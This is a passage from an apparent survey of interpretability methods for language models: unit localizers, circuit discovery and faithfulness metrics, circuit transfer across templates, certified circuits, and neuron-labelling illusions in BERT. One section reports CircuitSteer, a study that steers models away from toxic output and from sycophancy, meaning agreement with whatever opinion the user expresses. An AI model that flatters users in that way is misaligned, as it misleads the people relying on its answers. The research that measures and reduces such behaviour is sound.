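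For each unit, Welch's t-test compares the two sets of activations:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_T-\bar x_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_C^2/n_C}}.$$

The numerator is the unit's average on target inputs minus its average on control inputs. In the denominator, $s^2$ is the variance and $n$ the number of inputs in each set. If a unit averages 1.2 on 100 target inputs and 1.0 on 100 control inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, $t$ is 2.8.

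The usual rule keeps the 1% of units with the highest values. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of 3,072 units (86,016 in total), that is 860 units. The rule would keep 860 even if the contrast were meaningless, because some units always rank highest, so the resulting list needs a resampling baseline.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether different test sentences pick out the same grammar-selective units. They used BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and compared grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical partners. In seven models, they identified the top 1% of units separately from each half of a set. The two halves shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the set, compared with 1% expected by chance. (Sharing 63% corresponds to a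 Jaccard index of 0.46.) Because both halves come from one template, they also compared these units with units identified from three sentence collections that other people had built in other ways, covering subject-verb agreement and another kind of dependency. They found significant overlap there too.

BLiMP's 12 categories come from linguistic theory. If they also reflect how the models process language, sets in the same category should share more units than sets in different ones. This pattern was clearest in three categories, all concerned with agreement. Sets on determiners and nouns ("this cat", "these cats") shared 69% of their units on average, those on subjects and verbs 40%, and those on pronouns such as "himself" 23%. The three agreement categories also shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, compared with 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Sets within the quantifier and irregular-form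 categories shared few units with each other, although each set had stable units of its own.

So there is support for agreement as a category that the models use, but it is a loose one, since two types of agreement share far fewer units than two halves of the same test set do. The pattern also appeared in Russian and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

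Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether these methods pick out units with unusually large or variable activations instead of units that handle the ability in question. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the procedure on two separate halves of the data. The resulting lists shared 1.03% of their units, which is what chance predicts.

The random-label check is weaker than it looks. A t-test divides by the unit's own variability, so with random labels even a very noisy unit is unlikely to rank at the top twice. The concern is units that react to almost any real difference between two sets of sentences, and random labels contain no real difference, so the check would miss them. The overlaps between phenomena are better evidence. If a fixed group of outliers dominated every list, agreement would share much more than 6% to 8% of its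 units with other phenomena. No unit ranked in the top 1% for all 67 sets in any model, although one in the Gemma model did for 52.

Ablation gave mixed support for the units having a causal role. The researchers identified units using half of each set, then set those units to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma but 0.8 in DeepSeek. Replacing units with their average output, which disturbs outliers less than setting them to zero, also produced larger drops than removing random units. A test on an unrelated task would show whether the Gemma units serve grammar in particular.

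### Eight ways to find a theory-of-mind network

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same units for both. They built four sets of contrasting stories from earlier brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition.

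In one set, the target and control versions tell the same story and differ only in the question. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros in an economic game, but a glitch records her offer as one euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes, and the control question is how much money he will have. A second set contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date objects, such as a printed bus schedule that no longer matches the real times. The other sets concern intentions in moral judgement and in communication.

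The selection was stricter than a plain top 1%. The researchers recorded each unit at the last token before the answer, kept only units with a significant t-test after correction for multiple comparisons, and capped the list at 1% of all units. For some localizers they also required the unit to separate every target condition from every control condition, by scoring it on the lowest of the pairwise values:

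$$m_i=\min_{j,k}\,t\left(i,S_T^{(j)},S_C^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $S_T^{(j)}$ and $S_C^{(k)}$ are the individual target and control conditions, and $t$ is the test for unit $i$. Without this rule, a unit could be selected for responding very strongly to a single condition. The four sets, alone and combined, with and without the rule, gave eight localizers.

They tested stability in ten rounds, each time selecting units using 90% of the stories and checking them on the remaining 10%. The simple localizers separated new target stories from control stories in at least eight of the ten rounds, and the stricter ones did so in five to seven. When simple and stricter localizers used the same stories, they shared half to two-thirds of their units. The units from the communication stories were concentrated in the last layers, while those from the false-belief stories were in the middle and late layers.

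The transfer test used 20 models and existing benchmarks of theory of mind and pragmatics. Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. As a control, the researchers ablated the same number of units that had responded least to the contrast, which lowered accuracy slightly less. On the scale of their statistical model, ablating the selected units had an effect of 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than the control. Ablating units with no apparent connection to the ability would therefore have caused most of the loss.

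Results for individual localizers were less uniform. Ablating the selected units did more damage than the control only for the localizers built from the false-belief stories and the economic games, and only marginally for the stricter false-belief version. The localizer built from stories about communication should have been closest to pragmatics, but ablating its units did no more damage than the control, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. Ablating the units from the two successful sets also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. The units may serve a general ability to keep track of a story, which would explain the overlap with pragmatics without requiring a specialised network for reasoning about minds.

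These results support the researchers' conclusion that some units matter for both abilities. They give weaker support for the name "theory-of-mind network", because another accepted contrast for the same ability selects units with no special effect.

### An audit of selective neurons

Wu, Zhao and Chen (August 2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several such findings in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One finding was that models have neurons selective for numbers. A neuron might respond more as the number grows, or it might respond most to one number and less to those on either side, like some number neurons in animal brains. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number finds only the first kind, because a response that rises and then falls has a weak linear correlation. When they allowed for curved responses,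 they found neurons of the second kind in every model.

A further test presented the numbers as words instead of digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the responses of the peaked neurons to "17" and "seventeen" had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The peaked neurons respond to something about size in both formats, but a good part of the agreement would be there without any selectivity. They carried over less well in the Qwen models.

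The audit also tested language-selective neurons. If a model has separate neurons for Chinese and English, ablating the Chinese neurons should harm Chinese more than English, and ablating the English neurons should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this two-way result a double dissociation. Testing only one direction is not enough, because any damage to the model might harm Chinese more than English.

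Wu, Zhao and Chen ranked neurons by activation times the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured the loss on 44 new sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss significantly more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons raised it significantly more on English in only five models, so only those five showed the full double dissociation.

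A statistical test of the whole pattern was positive in all 17 models because it adds the Chinese and English effects, so a strong Chinese effect can make the sum positive even when the English effect is negative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese effect was 8.8 and the English effect was −4.2, so the sum was still positive. The negative figure means that removing the supposed English neurons harmed Chinese more than English, although its margin of error included zero. A researcher who reported only the combined test would say that the model has separate neurons for the two languages, but the results support only the Chinese half of that claim.

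The result also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. In nine of the models, they tried a second ranking, by how much more strongly a neuron fires for one language than for the other. With this ranking, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine models. Wu, Zhao and Chen describe the asymmetry as reversed, though by these counts it disappeared. The sentences were the same for both rankings. A neuron can fire strongly for a language without the model's predictions depending on it, so the rankings pick out different neurons, though both sets are called "language-selective".

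## Testing circuits found on one set of prompts

A head or neuron gets its type from its own score, but a circuit also includes the connections between components. Even GPT-2 small has about 30,000 connections, and a search through that many can return different circuits for two sets of prompts that the model handles in the same way. Testing whether a circuit holds on new prompts therefore requires running it on them, because finding a second circuit and comparing the two is not enough.

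### How researchers find and score a circuit

The search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the blocks in each layer that process every token separately). An edge runs from each component to every later component that can receive its output. A researcher can apply activation patching to a single edge, for example by giving one later component a head's normal output and another the head's output on a second prompt.

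To study subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL pair a clean prompt such as "The book on the table" with a corrupted one, "The books on the table", which calls for a plural verb. Researchers using this method run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then score each edge by how much the output changes when only that edge carries its corrupted value, usually averaging over many pairs. They remove the edges with small scores, and the rest form the circuit.

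Methods differ in how they get the scores. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries the edges one by one. It starts from the whole graph and removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e}\right)<\tau.$$

Here $p_{\text{model}}$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens, and $p_{C\setminus e}$ is the distribution when only the remaining edges carry clean values. The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

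Trying every edge takes a long time in a large model, so other methods estimate all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an activation. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps, averages the gradient $g_k$ over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation $a$. Wu and colleagues propose a variant, CEAP, that multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step:

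$$\text{EAP-IG: }\ (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: }\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Their proof uses an example in which an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 over three equal steps. The output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first and last steps but does not change in the middle one, so the activation's true contribution is 2/3. CEAP also gives 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the total rise, 5/3, and gets 1.11, which would rank this activation above one with a true contribution of 1. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, the CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did.

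To check the circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt again with clean values on the circuit's edges and corrupted values on all the others. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the answer, for instance as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with corrupted values on every edge. If $m$ is 0.8 for the full model, −0.6 with everything corrupted and 0.66 for the circuit, then $f=1.26/1.4=0.9$. Values above 1 are possible, because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the answer.

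The corrupted prompt largely determines which task the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues note that, in the sentences about Mary and John, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name. This differs from simply producing the right name.

Dividing by the full model's behaviour makes faithfulness scores unreliable when that behaviour is weak. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance of $f$ from 1, on single prompts. On one prompt it was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extremes came mostly from prompts on which the full model barely distinguished the two answers, which put the denominator close to zero. For example, if the denominators for two prompts are 0.80 and 0.01, and the circuit's numerators are 0.72 and 0.04, the faithfulness scores are 0.9 and 4. Their average is a useless 2.45,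 while the ratio of the sums is 0.76/0.81, or 0.94. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of sums. A tester who moves a circuit to new prompts should also use it, and should report how strongly the full model responds to those prompts.

### Published circuits on ordinary prompts

A circuit can do well on average but fail on a group of prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. The first is the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, supplies the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

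For each circuit, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the task's own templates, ran all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. The divergence averaged 5.2 for the name circuit, with a maximum of 14.6. It averaged 3.9 for the documentation circuit, with a maximum of 12.1, and 2.1 for the year circuit, with a maximum of 5.3.

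The name circuit did worst when the object John gives away was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. The year circuit held up better. In its ten worst cases, its most likely answer always matched the model's. The divergence was large mainly because a late year such as 94 leaves few correct completions, while the corrupted year 01 leaves nearly all of them.

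Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test was harsher than the original ones. In the original dataset for the name circuit, each corrupted prompt had the same object and place as its clean partner, but they let these differ. Nobody had searched for the edges that carry the object, so the circuit failed partly because the new test required it to do more. But the kisses and necklaces are ordinary values from the task's own list of only eight objects.

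The method is easy to reuse, and a rough check on bad cases takes only 59 prompts. The largest of 59 independent results lies above the 95th percentile about 95% of the time, since the chance that all 59 fall below it is $0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$. If the worst of 59 randomly chosen prompts gives an acceptable divergence, the tester can be fairly confident that no more than 5% of such prompts would give a larger one.

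### Circuits that change with the template

In two studies from June 2026, researchers tested how changing the prompts affects the circuit itself. Wu and colleagues changed the template. For each of three tasks (agreement, the Mary-and-John sentences and the year task), they took 1,000 prompts, used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They did this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, generally making the circuits large enough to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2.

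The circuits for agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other combinations of model and task. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may therefore be unattainable, because nobody can search the endless ways of phrasing it. For the same reason, a researcher who adjusts a known circuit cannot predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar phrasing. They see this dependence on phrasing as a weakness of the models, since a person would handle all the phrasings with one procedure.

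The argument's weak point is the inference from many templates to many circuits. The agreement set has fifteen sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version, but the circuits in GPT-2 small formed only two clear groups. If the circuits for new frames mostly fell into those groups, two circuits might cover the task.

What separates the groups is unclear, and Wu and colleagues write that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates share a circuit. The groups may differ in where the altered word appears. In six of the fifteen frames it is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". Its grammatical number is then already at the position where the model predicts the verb, so no attention head has to move it there. In the other frames, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", the altered noun comes earlier.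 This difference alone might produce two kinds of circuit, but that is a guess until someone sorts the frames this way and checks.

To show that circuits for different templates function differently, a researcher has to run the circuit from one template on prompts from another. Wu and colleagues report this test for the two prompts quoted in the last paragraph. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the prompt about teachers, the full model preferred the correct verb form by 0.12. That prompt's own circuit gave 0.07, while the circuit from the prompt about senators gave −0.22, favouring the wrong form. On the prompt about senators, the teachers circuit gave 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the senators circuit and 0.35 for the full model. This is one illustrative pair, with each circuit found on a single prompt, and the transfer failed in only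 one direction.

A second method also finds that circuits depend on the prompt template. According to the other June study, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced the flow of information through a model in one pass, without patching, for individual Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits clustered into what they call prompt families, and different templates produced systematically different circuits. A head could also keep its role across templates, for example as a name mover, while carrying different internal signals. Two circuits that share a head may therefore use it differently, so a high overlap needs as much checking as a low one. Franco and colleagues did not test circuits from one family on prompts from another either.

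Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model with mostly zero weights, which tends to have smaller circuits, would use one circuit for all templates. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one of similar quality on two Python tasks, closing a quotation and telling "else" from "elif". For quotations, the average Jaccard index between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. For "else", it was 0.39 in both. Sparsity did not merge the circuits, but they overlapped far more than random circuits of the same size (about 5% of all edges), which would have an expected index of roughly 0.03.

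### Phantom specialization

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why such overlaps are hard to interpret. They kept the task and format fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with random words.

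They counted how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text and formed four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words, matched for word length. A fifth, mixed condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three fresh samples of words and prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. They set one ACDC threshold per model on the mixed condition and used it for every band.

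A comparison of edges alone suggests specialization. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, and in the four larger models rarer words gave larger circuits. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Even circuits found on different samples from the same band had low overlap, and only 21% to 27% of edges in that model reappeared in all three samples from one band.

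The circuits worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. Their accuracy in the largest model averaged 88% on their own band and 86% on the others, and in Pythia-410M it averaged 96% and 95%. Bayat Makou and colleagues then kept only the edges present in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, these edges closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five conditions and the full circuit. They call the mismatch "phantom specialization" because the circuits have different edges but there is no reliable evidence that they compute anything different.

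They also tested the model without using the circuits. At the position where the model predicts the target, they replaced its state on one prompt with its state on another, from either the same band or a different one. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between swaps within a band and swaps across bands. The models did settle on their answer in later layers when the words were rare.

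Another of the paper's measures needs more caution. It adds a band's specific edges to the edges common to all conditions and compares the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. The gain on the other bands was 81% of the gain on the band itself in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the rest. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and it reports elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing. But here the gain on the band itself matches the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The figures therefore probably cover all the edges outside the common core. Several bands share many of these edges, so one would expect them to transfer. The results for whole circuits and for swapped states do not depend on this measure.

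Transfer was also uneven in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the others. A circuit found on common words would still lose a lot of accuracy on rare ones.

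### Could the test have found a real difference?

As a positive control for their procedure, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLPs did the reverse, which confirmed that these models used different parts for the two rules.

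The same procedure then found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two rules were very different and the models were tiny, so the control does not show that the procedure would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a model that had learned them from ordinary text.

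The main test also has limited power. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which were statistically significant in all five models. They attribute these to the way corrupted values enter the circuit, because the advantage vanished when they set the other edges to zero instead. That check is weak for the larger models, whose accuracy fell almost to chance with zeros. When the researchers used average values, the advantage was not significant, but in two models it was about seven points. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialized for their own bands. The circuits also ignore token positions, so the test can't detect whether two bands use the same edge at different places in the prompt.

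A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. Across the three bands that could be matched for word length, circuits lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points on other bands, and the loss was significant only in Pythia-410M. A core of edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. The pattern in the edges did not replicate, since circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and rarer words did not give larger circuits. All the prompts in this replication follow one six-token frame, so it does not test whether circuits hold across templates.

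The nearest they came to a change of template was to remove the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts in Pythia-160M.

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model, for comparison | 88.4% | 98.7% |

They report 96.7% transfer, the result of dividing each circuit's accuracy on the other prompts by its accuracy on its own. Transfer looks weaker in one direction when the circuits are compared on the same prompts. On standard prompts, the circuit from short prompts is 12 points less accurate than the circuit from standard prompts.

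The way researchers run a circuit can greatly change its measured accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues restored clean values only on the selected edges, but many studies restore every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head feeds 50 later components and the search selected one of those connections, the looser method restores all 50. When applied to the edges common to all conditions, the looser method raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. It can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect, even on new prompts.

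### Where the two studies disagree

| | Wu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The sentence template | How common the words are |
| Main tasks | Agreement, names, years, Python code | Copying, and agreement in one template |
| Search method | CEAP | ACDC, with EAP-IG as a check |
| Prompts behind each circuit in the comparison | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Overlap between conditions | Almost none between two groups of templates in GPT-2 small; 0.31 to 0.45 on code in models with sparse weights only | 0.37 to 0.76 |
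| Circuits run on other conditions | One pair of prompts | All circuits on all conditions |

The measurements are compatible, since a change in frequency may leave a mechanism unchanged while a new template requires a different one. An overlap close to zero is far below any found across the frequency bands. The circuit found also depends on the method, since EAP-IG and ACDC circuits for the same copying prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 to 0.60.

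Wu and colleagues treat low overlap between circuits as evidence that the model uses different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with an overlap index of 0.37 that were largely interchangeable. They conclude that overlap can't establish a difference in algorithms without a transfer test, and on that point they have the better argument. The average overlap between templates for quotations in the ordinary coding model was also 0.37, so nobody can tell from that figure whether the templates use different mechanisms. But Bayat Makou and colleagues have not shown that circuits transfer between templates, and a core that still works when the vocabulary changes might not work when the grammar changes.

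Experiments on the fifteen agreement frames would settle most of this. A researcher would draw three samples of 1,000 prompts from each frame and use both ACDC and CEAP to find a circuit for each sample. She would run each circuit on every frame, keeping clean values only on its selected edges, and compare it with the frame's own circuits on the same prompts. She would use the three samples to measure how much circuits differ by chance, and the two-rule models to check that the procedure can detect a difference. To test the claim about unseen templates, she would build a shared core from fourteen frames and test it on the fifteenth, holding out each frame in turn.

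If the core fails on most of the frames left out, Wu and colleagues are right that nobody can find the circuit from a sample of phrasings. If it works on nearly all of them, the separate circuits did not exist. Circuits might also transfer within each of the two groups but not between them, and the task would then need two circuits. In that case, sorting the frames by whether the altered noun comes last would test the guess about its position.

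Alternatively, Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would make it easier to predict the effect of adjusting a circuit, but it would also make "the circuit holds across the task" true by definition. A researcher who adopts this definition has to replace that claim with one that could be false, such as that all questions of a certain kind belong to the task.

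### Changing the contrast prompts

Some methods find circuits by comparing prompts that show a behaviour with prompts that do not. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, August 2026) uses such circuits to steer models away from toxic text and from sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user expresses. The nodes are features from sparse autoencoders. An edge links two features in neighbouring layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. The method keeps the 30 edges that best separate target prompts from contrast prompts, averages the directions of their features in each layer, and adds a multiple of that average to the model's activations. Saadatinia and colleagues call these edges approximations to causal influence.

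The Gemma-2-2B experiment kept the target prompts and replaced only the contrast prompts. The effect in the table is how much steering lowered the toxicity or sycophancy score.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
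| New draw from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

With general web text as the contrast, the toxicity circuit shared only four of its 30 edges with the original, but the steering vectors had a cosine of 0.60. That is far higher than unrelated directions would have in a space of this size, though well below 1, and the effect was about 30% smaller. The vectors are probably similar because they are averages. Different features can point in roughly the same direction, so lists with few members in common can have similar averages. Similarly, unstable features in sparse autoencoders jointly cover the same region from one training run to the next.

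For sycophancy, the method failed completely with unrelated text as the contrast set. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions, and Saadatinia and colleagues explain that a contrast set without that format cannot isolate the features of sycophancy, because the two sets then also differ in format. That does not explain why even a new draw from the same source removed four fifths of the effect. When they randomly divided the original prompts again, the effect held at 0.073. A tester who changes the contrast prompts should therefore measure the effect again, even when the new prompts look equivalent. The tester should not take a low edge overlap as failure or a similar steering vector as success.

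### What a certificate guarantees

The most formal response to unstable circuits is to prove that small changes to the prompts don't change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes each example from the discovery set with probability $p$, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on the remainder, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it reliably appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and is certified as excluded if it is reliably absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains, which also keeps the component out of the circuit.

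The guarantee covers any $r$ edits to the discovery set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

The formula follows from the probability $p^r$ that a run deletes all the edited examples, in which case the edits make no difference. A component's share of runs can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and it stays above one half as long as $p^r$ is greater than $1.5-\tau$. In the experiments on images, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95, which gives $r=1$, so the certificate covers a change to one image with 99.9% confidence. Larger sets allow more changes, and Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59. With the same $\tau$, the formula gives 59 when each run deletes 99% of the examples.

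They say that membership doesn't change, but the formula guarantees only that it stays the same in a majority of runs. Suppose a component appears in every run, and someone adds one example that always makes the algorithm drop it. With $p$ at 0.6, the component now appears in 60% of runs. That is still a majority, but a researcher who applied the 95% rule again would abstain.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits found on ordinary ImageNet photographs on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs. Certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full network. Circuits can score higher than the full network because each one belongs to a single class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. This accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether a circuit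 reproduces what the network does. The results show that these circuits favour their own class under new conditions, which can help someone who wants to know what the network associates with crocodiles. They do not show how the network processes the images it gets wrong.

The language results are closer to the usual test. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on the original Mary-and-John prompts with 58% fewer edges. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the task, accuracy was 91% for certified circuits, 85% for EAP-IG circuits and 79% for the full model, so here too the circuits did better than the model they describe.

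A certificate gives little assurance that a circuit will work on a new template. If all 1,000 prompts in a discovery set follow one template, so does every random subset, and edges that serve only that template can appear in nearly every run and be validly certified. Switching templates replaces all 1,000 prompts, far more than a radius of 1 or even 59 covers. A researcher who needs the circuit to work on several templates has to test it on each one.

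## Testing the meanings given to neurons, features and probes

A list of edges shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts respond to. Researchers describe this by labeling each unit in ordinary words. They run the model on a large collection of text, rank the passages by how strongly each activates the unit, read the top few and name what they have in common. A large model has far more units than people can inspect, so a second language model now usually reads the passages and writes the label.

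The public directory Neuronpedia publishes such labels. For example, a small Google model labeled one feature of the model Qwen3-32B "James Haley or names like James+last name". The examples on the feature's page come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, about two million tokens from one text collection. The label describes only the feature's strongest responses in that collection. Treating it as the feature's meaning assumes that other collections would yield the same label and that weaker responses follow the same rule as the strongest ones.

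### Neurons in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the first of these assumptions in 2021. Their example neuron in BERT responded to questions about song meanings on Quora and to dated historical events on Wikipedia. When they ran BERT on sentences from online novels, the sentences that activated the neuron most described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out how common this was, they ran BERT on 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT adds a special marker to the start of every sentence, and they used the final layer's activation at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, to represent the sentence. A "neuron" in this study is one of the 768 numbers. The researchers also scored sentences along random directions,

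$$\text{score}(x)=\langle x,v\rangle=\sum_{l=1}^{768}x_l v_l,$$

where $x$ is the sentence's activation and $v$ a list of 768 weights. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the score is a single neuron's activation. If the weights are random, the direction mixes all the neurons and has no special status in the network.

For each neuron or direction, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring sentences from a collection. Two annotators then judged whether the ten shared a pattern, such as a topic or a sentence structure. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were the top scorers or had been picked at random.

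| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.1 |

The top-scoring sentences clearly had something in common, but the patterns changed with the collection. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The sets from the four collections add up to exactly 25 for neurons and 33 for random directions, so these numbers seem to count sets of sentences, not distinct neurons and directions. If so, the average of 2.5 comes from at least eight but fewer than 25 neurons.

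More troublingly, the random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and those patterns covered as many of the ten sentences. A convincing theme among a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a specific function, because an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons would have produced one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest in any direction are likely to come from the same cluster at the edge, so they resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy. The same direction therefore leads to one cluster among Quora questions and an unrelated one among sentences from novels.

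"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. For example, higher activation might go with more questions about songs on Quora but be unrelated to songs in novels. A local concept is a cluster with no such direction. For example, sentences about mathematics may lie close together without mathematics becoming steadily more common in any direction.

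A count of words showed how often the first two kinds occur. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. They did this for 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every collection. Five groups in random order would show a steady trend with probability

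$$\frac{2}{5!}=\frac{1}{60}\approx 1.7\%.$$

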